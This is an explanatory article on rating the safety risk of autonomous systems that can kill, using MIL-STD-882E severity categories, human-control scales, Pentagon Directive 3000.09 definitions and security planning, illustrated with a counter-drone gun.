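# Rating the risk of autonomous systems that can kill: human control, severity and security planning

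## What a risk rating is and why human control affects it

A risk rating is a class or level, such as "High", "Medium" or a number from 1 to 5, that an organisation gives to a machine, or to one of its functions, before anyone builds, buys or uses it. The rating is based on a judgement of how badly the machine could hurt someone and how likely that is, and it determines which rules apply for testing, approval and protection. Engineers rate lifts, power tools and chemical plants this way. It is harder to rate autonomous systems that can kill, such as weapons that pick out targets, self-driving cars, aircraft on autopilot and insulin pumps that set a patient's dose. Their rating also depends on how much a person can still decide, or stop, once the machine is running.

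### Hazard, severity and likelihood

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard that American weapons programmes know as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. For example, a heavy motorised garage door may close when someone presses a remote control, even if a child is standing underneath. The possibility that the door will hit a child is a hazard, and it exists even if no mishap ever happens.

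Severity is how bad the worst credible outcome would be. The Department uses four categories, in ascending order: Negligible (for instance, an injury that causes no lost workdays), Marginal, Critical and Catastrophic. One possible death is enough for Catastrophic, as is permanent total disability or a loss of $10 million or more. The garage door therefore belongs in the top category, and so does an airliner's flight control software, because the scale has no higher category for three hundred deaths than for one. If every system under discussion can kill, severity alone cannot separate them, and another factor is needed to tell their risks apart.

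For ordinary machinery, risk is the combination of a mishap's severity and its likelihood, meaning how often it will happen. The Department's likelihood levels run from Frequent down to Improbable, which it generally takes to mean less than one in a million, with a separate level for hazards that designers have removed. A light beam across a garage doorway, which reverses the door when a child interrupts it, lowers the likelihood that the door will crush a child. It doesn't change the severity, because the door is just as heavy if it does come down on a child. A matrix converts each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low.

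The rating determines how much work and scrutiny the system gets. For the most critical class of software, the Department requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. Software with no bearing on safety needs none of this. The rating also affects who must agree to the risk before a programme exposes people to a known hazard. An official with the proper authority has to accept the risk, and for Serious and High risks a representative of the future users must agree first.

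The same logic applies to protection. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to match a weapon's safety features, tamper-proofing and cybersecurity to the consequences of a failure. A gun that could kill bystanders should have stronger physical and digital protection than a camera that could only lose its footage.

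### Four degrees of human control

A gun that shoots down drones at the edge of an air base can serve as an example. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a surge of unauthorised drone flights over American bases, and a memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pressed for faster approval of weapons against them. The gun sits on a motorised mount. Radar and a camera pick up small flying objects, and software classifies each one as a drone or as something else. The gun is meant to destroy machines, but it can kill people if the software classifies a light aircraft as a drone or if rounds that miss come down beyond the fence.

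The base could set up this one gun with any of four degrees of human control:

- Assistance-only: the software detects the drone and marks it on a screen, and a soldier aims and fires.
- Human approval: the gun aims by itself and can fire, but only after an operator says yes to that particular drone.
- Human supervision: the gun selects drones and fires by itself unless a watching operator stops it.
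- Fully autonomous: once somebody has switched it on, the gun selects and fires with nobody positioned to intervene.

Human approval is roughly what many writers call "human in the loop", and human supervision is what they call "human on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* pairs the two phrases with the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons. The match is loose, because a semi-autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense may attack a whole group that an operator has selected, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, so one approval can cover several targets. The Pentagon also counts operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so an "autonomous weapon system" in an American document may still have an operator who can stop it.

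The degree of human control depends on how people have set the machine up and what orders they have given, as well as on what the machine can do. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril. It can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target. A rating has to apply to a particular configuration, because a change of settings or orders could put the same airframe in a different class overnight. Formal autonomy scales help to specify that configuration.

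### Why a person can lower the rating

Suppose the gun's software mistakes a light aircraft for a drone. In the fully autonomous configuration, there is no further check before the gun fires. If a human must approve firing, an operator can look at the camera picture, see a cockpit, and refuse. The gun then fires on the aircraft only if the software is wrong and the operator misses the error. The operator is one more barrier between a failure and a death, like the light beam in the garage.

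A little arithmetic shows how much such a barrier could be worth. An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against one target, and for each engagement that the software proposes:

chance of a wrongful shot = chance that the software picks a wrong target × chance that the person fails to stop it, given that error

If, for illustration, the software is wrong once in 1,000 times and the operator misses one in ten of those errors, the chance of a wrongful shot is one in 10,000, compared with one in 1,000 without an operator. The case for a lower rating rests entirely on this tenfold reduction.

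The weak point in this calculation is the phrase "given that error", because the operator's miss rate has to be measured only when the software is wrong. That rate may be much higher than the operator's average. If the screen shows only a red square with the word "drone", the operator has no independent way to tell a drone from a Cessna and will approve nearly every mistake. The miss rate then approaches one, and the operator's presence barely reduces the risk.

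Human control can change how often the harm happens but not how severe it is. The people in the light aircraft die whether or not an operator approved the shot, so human control cannot take a lethal system out of the Catastrophic severity category.

For software, though, whether somebody can intervene takes the place of an estimate of likelihood, rather than just adjusting it. The Department of Defense holds that the failure probability of a single software function is difficult to determine at best, and that past data cannot supply it, since most software is specific to its application. Engineers can look up the failure rate of a steel bracket, but a new target classifier has no such history. MIL-STD-882E therefore pairs severity with the degree of control that the software has over dangerous hardware. The highest degree is software that acts with no planned opportunity for anyone, or any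 other safeguard, to detect the problem and step in.

If the operator does nothing, for example because they have fallen asleep, a gun that requires human approval does not fire, while a gun under human supervision keeps firing. Human approval therefore protects better against wrongful shots, but it works worse when a real attack is under way and no one answers the prompt.

Holding fire also carries a significant risk. The Department of Defense states in Directive 3000.09 that minimising failures does not mean driving the risk to its lowest level by never firing. Hegseth's memorandum, as Vincent describes it, goes further and requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". For bases under threat, this is a fair consideration when a commander decides whether to accept the danger to a passing aircraft, but it is no reason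 to rate that danger lower than it is.

A person's involvement lowers a system's risk rating only if that person has information about what the system is doing, time to act on it, the authority to refuse or stop, and a working means of stopping the system. Directive 3000.09 covers much of this. It requires weapons to have controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An operator-supervised weapon must also give the operator time to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The operator's authority, however, comes mostly from orders and from how superiors treat an operator who refuses.

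A pilot can lack important information even when every instrument works. *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems* (Sheh, Geappen and Harriss) describes a small drone that corrects for wind automatically. This helps in gusty weather, especially if the pilot is a novice. But in a strong headwind, the drone may be moving slowly over the ground while flying through the air close to its mechanical limits. The pilot sees a slow, steady drone, orders a sharp manoeuvre, and may lose it. The automation has removed one risk but added another, because the pilot does not know how close the drone is to its limits.

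Another reason to give human control only limited credit is that the Department of Defense ranks warnings, procedures and training among the least effective ways of reducing risk. Its ranking, from most to least effective, is designing the hazard out, changing the design to reduce the hazard, adding engineered safety features, adding warning devices, and using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For hazards that could kill, the Department advises programmes to avoid relying on the last group alone. An operator who watches a screen for an alert and follows a drill depends on the two weakest kinds of measure. Experiments are needed to find out how often such operators catch a machine's errors, and a rater who assumes the rate is guessing at the most important number.

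### Safety, security and the security plan

Safety is about accidents, and security is about deliberate attack. If a garage door falls because a spring has worn out, that is a safety failure. It is a security failure if a burglar opens the door by copying the remote control's signal, even though every part of the door worked as intended. Sheh and colleagues adopt a definition of cybersecurity that covers preventing damage to computers and communications systems, protecting them and restoring them, so that information stays available, intact and confidential and people can verify where it came from.

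Separate teams often handle safety and security, with separate paperwork, which leaves a gap for a system that can kill. A mishap under MIL-STD-882E involves unintentional harm, so a safety analyst who read the definition strictly could leave out an intruder who turns the gun on the base's own aircraft. The Department of Defense closes the gap in Directive 3000.09 by defining "failure" broadly. The causes it lists include human error, malfunctions and coding mistakes, as well as cyber-attacks, jamming, decoys and infiltration of the supply chain. Any of them can lead to an unintended engagement, the term for force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target.

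The calculation also fails if someone attacks the system. The figure of one in 10,000 came from multiplying the probabilities of two failures that coincide only by chance. Someone who has broken into the gun's network can make both happen together, by feeding a false radar track to the software and a matching false picture to the operator's screen, or by blocking the stop command just before the gun fires. A rating is too low if it counts the operator as a barrier against accidents without considering whether an intruder could remove that barrier.

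Autonomy tends to make such break-ins easier. Sheh and colleagues point out that a system with less human oversight often has more connections to other systems, because it now fetches data that people used to handle. Each connection is a possible way in. The intruder may be trying to reach something more valuable through the network, and may target the machine only because it is the least protected device there.

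Safety and security measures can also conflict. A stop button that anyone nearby can press protects against accidents, but a saboteur could press it too and leave the base undefended when the drones arrive. A password would make sabotage harder, but it would also cause a delay of several seconds for an operator who has just recognised a light aircraft and needs to stop the gun. If separate teams handle safety and security, each could do its own part correctly and the gun could still be badly designed.

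Decisions about security go into a security plan, which records where the system begins and ends, how much harm would follow if its information leaked, became corrupted or became unavailable, which protective measures the owner has chosen, and which departures from the rules somebody has accepted. For the gun, the plan would have to specify whether the radar feed and the technician's laptop are part of the system. It would also have to reflect the degree of human control, because an intruder who takes over the software can open fire if the gun is fully autonomous but can put a false mark on a soldier's screen if the gun is assistance-only.

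Licata, McWhite and colleagues (2026) updated the American guidance on these plans in *Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems*, which replaced a version from 2006. They wrote it for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that publishes much of the government's security guidance. NIST's bulletin, *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*, describes three linked plans for each system, covering security, privacy and risks from suppliers. It also encourages owners to keep the plans in machine-readable form, so that software can collect data and report on the system's condition in real time. This suits an autonomous weapon, whose software may change many times in its life.

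### The procedure in order

Rating a system and planning its security involves the following steps. The rater may need to return to an earlier step after finding, for example, that a stop command arrives too late.

1. Establish who or what decides on each harmful action the system can take.
2. Rate the worst credible harm.
3. Combine that severity with the degree of human control to get a risk rating.
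4. Test whether the person catches errors under realistic conditions, and withdraw the credit if not.
5. Turn the rating into security requirements and record them in the security plan.
6. Protect the means of control (the displays, the communication links and the stop command) against attack.
7. Ask a named official to accept or refuse the residual risk, meaning whatever risk remains after all these measures.
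8. Rate the system again whenever its software, its task, its surroundings or its degree of human control changes.

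## Establishing how much control the human has

To rate a system, an assessor first lists the harmful things it can do and finds out who or what decides on each one. The answer often varies within one machine. On the counter-drone gun, software may do all the searching and aiming while an operator decides on every shot. Recording only "autonomous" or "not autonomous" leaves out who controls the step that kills. Engineers and governments have devised several scales that describe this control more exactly.

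### Scales for sharing a decision

A much-cited scale came out of work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles from a distance, and described ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Later writers usually word the levels roughly like this:

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest configuration of the gun |
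|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A gun with plain sights |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Assistance-only |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Assistance-only |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Assistance-only |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Human approval |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Human supervision |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Human supervision if the person can still stop what follows, otherwise fully autonomous |
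| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Fully autonomous |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Fully autonomous |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Fully autonomous |

The boundary between levels 5 and 6 is the most useful one for a rater, because at level 5 the gun fires only if the operator approves, while at level 6 it fires unless the operator vetoes it. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards. That information can't help the people in the first aircraft, but an operator who hears at once that the gun has fired may be able to prevent a second shot.

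The ten levels mostly cover choosing and acting, with little about where the operator's information comes from. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function has its own range from manual to automatic. A gun that needs human approval is highly automatic in three of the four, since a person takes part only in the selection. The human check might be weak even though the operator has full authority to refuse, because everything the operator knows about the target has already passed through the software.

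Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the degree of automation for each function based on its effects on people, including their workload, situation awareness and skills. Critics have questioned how much this helps in real design work. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered some of those doubts with a trade-off model, in which a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but leaves people less able to recover when the automation fails. A risk rater cares mainly about the failures, so good routine performance is weak evidence of how much credit the operator deserves.

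Car makers use a different scale, standard J3016 from the engineering society SAE International, which defines six levels of driving automation. At level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving. A level 1 feature either steers or controls speed, and a level 2 feature does both while the driver keeps watching the road. At level 3 the feature does all the driving within set conditions, such as a motorway in dry weather, but a person has to take over when alerted. A level 4 feature can bring the car to a safe state by itself if nobody responds. A level 5 feature can do the same, with no limits on where and when it works.

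A J3016 level applies to a driving feature while it is in use, so the same car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in town. The standard is also unusually clear about who must act when something goes wrong. A gun that gets no reply from its operator can hold its fire, but someone or something has to bring a car travelling at 110 km/h to a stop. The level describes only the roles of the driver and the system, and car makers rate the danger under separate safety standards.

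### The Pentagon's tests for weapons

The US military sorts weapons into categories instead of numbered levels. The categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on how advanced the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An old weapon can therefore be autonomous. Just Security gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s.

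The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to engage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and guide the munition to the target, provided that the operator keeps control over selection. The gun with human approval meets this definition even if the operator does nothing except approve. The definition requires a person to make the choice, but doesn't require that person to know enough to make it well.

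A specific target group must be a discrete one, such as a particular formation of tanks. A general class of targets doesn't count, and neither does a type, such as one model of tank. An operator who approves "the four drones now crossing the north fence" has selected a specific group. If the operator approves "all quadcopters until midnight", the gun selects the targets, so it is an autonomous weapon during that period.

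Some homing missiles are harder to classify because they lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody is watching. The Department counts these as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only targets that an operator chose. The classification therefore depends partly on how well a crew aims and times the launch, which inspecting the missile would not reveal.

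Officials sometimes describe these rules loosely. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites a Defense Department official as saying that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not an operator in the loop, and expressly provides for weapons that need no operator input after activation. President Donald Trump ordered an update of the Directive by early September 2026, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 definitions are the ones to use.

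### Why one number is not enough

A few months before the Pentagon first issued the Directive, its own advisers recommended that it abandon numbered "levels of autonomy." The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) made this recommendation after reviewing many military-funded studies on the subject.

The Board's main complaint was that a machine can be at several levels at once, because it performs many functions at the same time and only some of them need a person. The division of work also changes during a mission. A drone might take off by itself, follow a human pilot's commands over the target, and then fly itself home if it loses contact. The Board said that Sheridan's scale described the division of work at a given moment, and that planners had misread it as a series of stages through which whole vehicles should advance. Sheridan, too, remarked in 2000 that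 people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

According to the Defense Science Board, this misreading led programmes to pursue higher levels by concentrating on the computer and neglecting how it would work with its operators. The resulting designs were brittle, working poorly in unforeseen conditions and needing extra staff to make up for what they could not do.

In place of levels, the Board proposed that designers decide explicitly which mental tasks go to the computer and which to a person, and examine the result from three viewpoints:

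- Rank: what the vehicle operator, the team leader and the mission commander each control.
- Time: how the division of work changes between the start, the main part and the end of a mission.
- Trade-offs: what the design gives up in return for each gain. For instance, a system that performs very precisely in familiar situations may be more brittle in new ones.

Examining control by rank is especially informative for the gun. The base commander might choose the mode, a team leader might draw the sector in which the gun can fire, and the operator might only answer prompts. If the sector includes the approach path of a civilian airfield, the most important human decision was the team leader's, made days before the operator started work.

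The Board's objection is a convincing account of how these machines work, but an official still has to classify the gun before deciding how much testing it needs. The Board was writing for designers and wanted the military to use more autonomy. It argued that all autonomous systems have human supervisors at some level, and that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. This does not help someone rating the gun's risk, because a commander who ordered it switched on yesterday supervises it in some sense but cannot save the light aircraft in front of it now.

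### Splitting the task into five functions

A workable method is to describe human control function by function, as the Board wanted, and only then derive the class. Five functions are enough for most lethal systems: detect, identify, select, act and stop. The first four are close to those of Parasuraman and colleagues. Stopping should be listed separately because a person who has no part in the other four may still be able to prevent a death.

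For the gun with human approval, the division might look like this:

| Function | What the software does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Picks up flying objects by radar and camera | Nothing |
| Identify | Labels each object as a drone or something else | Compares the label with the camera picture |
| Select | Proposes a target | Says yes or no |
| Act | Aims, times the shot and fires | Nothing |
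| Stop | Ceases fire on command | Presses the stop button |

An assessor should fill in such a table by examining the software, reading the written orders and watching real crews, because a sales brochure may describe a mode that nobody uses. The Department of Defense requires a weapon's controls to indicate clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. If three trained operators fill in the table differently, the assessor has found a fault in the design or the training before the weapon is fired. The assessor then asks four questions about each function.

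An assessor should check whether the operator has evidence that the software did not produce. The software's label and the picture can both be wrong if they come from the same dirty lens. It also matters who sees the evidence. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single piloted drone involves three to six people. They include a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, and a commander who decides whether to attack. The assessor should record what the commander sees, even if the pilot has the better view.

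**How long do they have?** For an approaching target, a rough answer is:

time to decide = (distance at detection − last useful firing distance) ÷ speed − time the machine needs

Suppose the radar detects a drone at 1,200 metres, flying at 30 metres per second, and the gun must fire before the drone comes within 300 metres. The drone covers that distance in 30 seconds. If the software takes 5 seconds to classify it and the gun takes 3 seconds to aim, the operator has 22 seconds, which is enough for a careful look. If eight drones arrive together and the operator takes them one by one, the operator has less than 3 seconds for each, even before counting the time the gun needs to aim again. The same configuration may therefore provide a real check on a quiet day but almost none during an attack.

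Under human supervision, the operator can intervene only between when the screen shows the selected target and when the gun fires. In that time, the operator has to notice the selection, recognise the mistake and press the stop button, and the signal has to reach the gun. The first burst would do unacceptable damage to a light aircraft, so a stop command that takes effect after it does not meet the Directive's condition for operator-supervised weapons.

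If a gun fires when eight seconds pass without an answer from the operator, it is under human supervision, at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, even if the prompt on the screen reads "Engage? Yes / No" and the manual calls this human approval. Assessors can easily check for this by letting the prompt time out during a test with the gun unloaded.

**What happens if the link is lost?** If someone cuts the cable between the gun and the control room, the gun might hold fire, finish an engagement the operator has already approved, or start selecting targets by itself. In the last case, the gun is fully autonomous for as long as the cable is cut, and an enemy can choose when that happens.

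Letting a weapon complete an approved attack on its own is a milder change, but it still removes a safeguard. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles before it strikes, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link. The weapon counted as semi-autonomous because a person had chosen the target, but without the link that person could no longer call off the attack if a bus pulled up beside the target.

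The same questions apply to machines not intended as weapons. In an automated insulin pump, a sensor detects the patient's glucose level, software interprets the reading and selects a dose, and the pump delivers it. The patient can stop delivery while awake, but cannot while asleep, which is about a third of the day. If the sensor link fails, the pump can fall back to a preset rate or stop, and either could be harmful. A pump, like a car, may have no safe default, and the assessor needs to record this along with the degree of control.

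To assign a class from the table, the assessor identifies the last point at which a person can still prevent the harm. If the system can't take lethal action without a person's informed approval, it belongs in the human approval class. If that last point varies with circumstances, a cautious assessor classifies the system by the condition with the least human control that it can reach under its existing orders, including loss of the communications link.

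### When an approval goes out of date

A human's approval of an attack applies to the situation at the time, which can change before the weapons arrive. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. At launch, the formation is a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

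The argument for allowing it is that the tanks are the same ones the operator chose, which would be persuasive if a sensor had followed each one continuously since the approval. Without such tracking, the drones can only search an area for vehicles that resemble tanks, so they are looking for a type of target. The Department excludes types from its definition of a specific target group, and it is hard to see why restricting the search to an area would change that.

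The circle may also be large. A tank moving at 20 km/h can travel almost 7 km in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres. Doubling the delay quadruples the area the approval covers, which includes any ambulances and tractors there.

Directive 3000.09 partly answers this question. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. This suggests that when the tanks scatter, the swarm should request further input, or end the engagement if jamming prevents the request. But the rule works only if the commander's intention was specific enough to program, and an order such as "Destroy that formation" doesn't specify what to do with half of it.

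An assessor can deal with much of this by asking how long an approval lasts and what cancels it. For the gun, an approval to fire on one drone might expire after ten seconds, or as soon as the radar loses track of that drone. Without such limits, the approval could carry over to whatever the radar picks up next in the same part of the sky.

### What a system can do and what its owner allows

The Pentagon's definitions awkwardly allow a weapon to be both autonomous and semi-autonomous, because they define the first by what the weapon "can" do and the second by what its users intend. The Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril's Lattice software lets several of these drones recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm under one operator. The Altius may well be autonomous by capability, but it is semi-autonomous by intended use because its operators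 approve each target.

In practice, the Department gives most weight to intended use. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if its users do not intend it to work autonomously in any mode.

Intentions are hard to establish from outside, as the dispute over the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, shows. Libyan government forces used the drone in the country's civil war, according to a 2021 United Nations report. Just Security recounts that it reportedly found and attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection to its operator, and some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator fully performs the drone's precision strikes. The drone's specifications and the company's policy can't show how its users had set it up for those attacks.

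The argument for rating by capability is that orders can change within hours while the software stays the same. A commander whose base is under attack has a strong reason to switch to the faster mode, and an intruder need not follow the orders. The unused mode may also be more dangerous, because the owner may have tested only the mode it planned to use.

However, the risk to people near the weapon depends on how its owner runs it. Just Security treats the choice to let a weapon act alone as part of what makes it autonomous. If raters looked only at capability, two identical guns would get the same rating even if one needed an operator's approval for each shot and the other needed none. Owners could then not improve a weapon's rating by paying for operators. Automatic tracking and aiming are also common enough that many weapons may be one software change away from acting alone. A top class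 that included all of them would not help an official identify the ones that needed the most attention.

The authorised configuration is the better guide to the risk of accidents, provided that nobody can leave it by mistake or without others noticing, while capability is the better guide to the risk of deliberate attacks, because the attacker chooses the mode. A careful assessor therefore records both, along with the barrier between them, which might be an instruction in a manual, a password, or a firing circuit that stays open until the operator closes a switch. The instruction deserves very little credit because it takes no effort to ignore. The switch is a stronger barrier because somebody would have to rewire the gun before it could fire by itself.

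### Whether to classify the weapon or the network

An assessor may answer every question correctly and still assign the wrong class by defining the system too narrowly. CSIS argues that governments pay too much attention to the drone or missile and too little to the software that directs it. This software combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and can determine what to strike and when. Because the Pentagon defines autonomy by function, the software could meet the "select and engage" test by itself. CSIS wants the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands one.

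The argument draws on the war in Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine fields about 400 types of drone and connects them through Delta, battlefield software that volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map. The argument is partly a forecast, because CSIS expects software of this kind to soon make lethal decisions without an operator.

The problem can arise with simple equipment, though. Suppose the air base connects six counter-drone guns to one program, and each gun fires only at targets it receives already marked "selected". All six guns are under human approval if a person at the central console adds the mark, but if the program adds it, the guns and the program together form one autonomous weapon. A rater could not tell which is the case by inspecting a single gun, and the gun's paperwork could truthfully state in either case that it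 never selects a target.

This could be missed under the existing Directive, because it does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". An office that buys the central program separately could argue that it is buying only software. The problem will grow if companies succeed in selling what Scale AI, an American AI company, calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. According to Just Security, it is unclear where agentic warfare would fall in the Pentagon's categories.

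However, the institute's proposal could also draw the boundary too widely. It would include any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which on a broad reading could cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries. The "select and engage" test is more useful here. A map that shows soldiers where the enemy is leaves the choice of target to them, but a program that assigns targets to guns may not.

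The assessor can find the system's boundary by tracing one engagement from the first sensor to the trigger and including everything that can change which target the gun shoots at or when it fires. At the air base, the system includes the radar feed, the central program and the operator's console, but not the software that reorders ammunition.

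## Rating the possible harm and combining it with the degree of control

Once an assessor knows what belongs to the system and who decides on each harmful action, they rate how much harm each action could cause. American weapons programmes take their severity scale from MIL-STD-882E, and the Department of Defense lets them change it only with formal approval.

### The four severity categories

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
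|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one workday | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
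| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no workdays | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A hazard belongs in the highest category for which it meets at least one criterion. A $10 million drone that could crash in an empty desert is therefore rated Catastrophic, and so is a gun that could kill a child. An official can't tell from the category alone whether anyone could die, so it helps to record which criterion determined the rating.

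The thresholds are abrupt. If a battery fire could put two soldiers in hospital for a week with burns that heal, the hazard is Marginal. If it could put three in hospital, the hazard is Critical. Because the ratings depend on what "could" happen, assessors have to consider only credible outcomes. A dropped laptop could in theory kill someone, but the scale would be useless if it therefore gave laptops the same severity rating as machine guns.

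In the ordinary matrix of severity against likelihood, a Catastrophic hazard is a High risk if it is Frequent, Probable or Occasional, a Serious risk if Remote, and a Medium risk if Improbable, but never a Low risk. Only removing the hazard altogether can lower the rating further. The Department does not accept training, warnings or protective equipment as removing it, so a gun that can kill bystanders stays at Medium or above however good its operators are.

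### Whose deaths count

The severity table counts all victims equally. The Department of Defense tells programmes to consider effects on both personnel and the public, including the gun's crew, soldiers from another unit, the pilot of a passing aircraft and a farmer beyond the fence.

For uncrewed aircraft without full certification, Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) adjusts the amount of technical scrutiny to several factors, including the risk to life of "second" parties (roughly, people whose work brings them near the aircraft) and "third" parties (roughly, members of the public). The distinction is worth borrowing because a soldier beside an autonomous gun has training and knows that it may move, while a farmer nearby has neither advantage and never agreed to the danger. An American assessor can add a note to the severity category listing who is exposed, even though the note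 won't change the category.

Change 1 to the standard, which the Department issued on 27 September 2023, addresses civilians more explicitly. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traces the change to a Pentagon plan for reducing civilian harm. The plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as making a munition safe, aborting an attack after launch and adjusting the size of the blast. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the standard's distinction between harm to civilians and harm to combatants as unusual and attributes it to the standard's use for combat systems.

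The new definition of civilian harm differs from the older definition of a mishap. As Hales quotes it, civilian harm results from military operations "during the conduct of hostilities". The wording doesn't require the harm to be unintentional, so it can include bystanders whose deaths a commander foresaw when ordering a strike. A mishap must be unintentional but can happen at any time. If the gun shoots down a light aircraft near an American base in peacetime, the deaths count as a mishap but not as civilian harm. An assessor who uses only one of the definitions will miss some deaths.

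The severity rating excludes the deaths of enemy combatants whom the operators meant to kill, because those deaths are not mishaps. Without this exclusion, every weapon would have a Catastrophic hazard whenever it worked as intended. Lawyers and commanders judge whether the killing is lawful or wise, and a low safety risk is not evidence on either question.

The exclusion should depend on whom the operator meant to harm, not on whether the operator meant to fire. Suppose an operator approves a shot at a Cessna, mistaking it for a drone. The shot is deliberate but the deaths are not, and the Department of Defense would call this an unintended engagement under Directive 3000.09. If deliberate firing were enough to exclude a death, the safety analysis would omit every wrongful shot that a person approved, and human approval would look perfectly safe.

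Foreseen side effects are harder to classify. People at the base know that rounds which miss a drone will come down somewhere, though nobody wants them to hit the farmer. It is sensible to treat the farmer's death as a mishap because it was not part of the plan. The Department's definition of a mishap expressly includes environmental damage from planned events but has no matching clause for deaths.

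A system can also fail by doing nothing. The Department defines a safety-critical function as one whose incorrect operation, or failure to operate, will directly cause a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. An insulin pump that delivers no insulin clearly fits this definition. A gun that fails to respond to a real attack fits it less well, because the attacker intended the resulting deaths. An assessor can record that danger separately as a mission failure.

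### When the software only contributes to a death

Some software doesn't control a weapon but still helps people decide whom to kill. A program might search intercepted calls and drone footage and produce a list of suspected enemy positions, which officers then pass to an artillery unit. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, gives "Engage or not to engage" as an example of what a military recommendation system might produce.

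Such a program belongs in the analysis. The Department of Defense defines a safety-critical item as hardware or software that could "potentially contribute" to a hazard with Catastrophic or Critical consequences. This definition is broader than its definition of a safety-critical function. The UK Ministry of Defence's rules on military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, are similarly broad. They cover object recognition in surveillance systems and tools that suggest courses of action, as well as software in autonomous machines.

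A wrong entry on the target list has a severity of Catastrophic because it can kill a family in a misidentified house, just as an autonomous gun can kill a family by mistake. The degree of control already accounts for the officers who review the list, so a rater who also lowers the severity because of them counts them twice.

Indirect software can do more damage than a single gun. A fault in the gun's software endangers whoever is in front of it, but a fault in list-making software could send hundreds of wrong addresses to many artillery crews before anyone noticed. The severity scale has no category for this either, so the assessor should note how many people one fault could endanger.

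The analysis needs a limit, or it would include the officers' payroll software. A practical test is to imagine a wrong output and trace its effects through the organisation, assuming that everybody does their job normally. If the error would endanger someone, the software belongs in the analysis.

### Why testing can't supply the missing probability

Steel brackets crack at different times because of small differences in the metal and the loads. An engineer can test a thousand of them, count the failures and estimate how many will break next year. Software doesn't wear out, and every copy contains the same faults. A fault that makes the gun misread white wings against snow will cause an error whenever that scene occurs, but never when there is no snow. The software's failure rate therefore depends on how often it encounters scenes that trigger its faults, which may be unknown.

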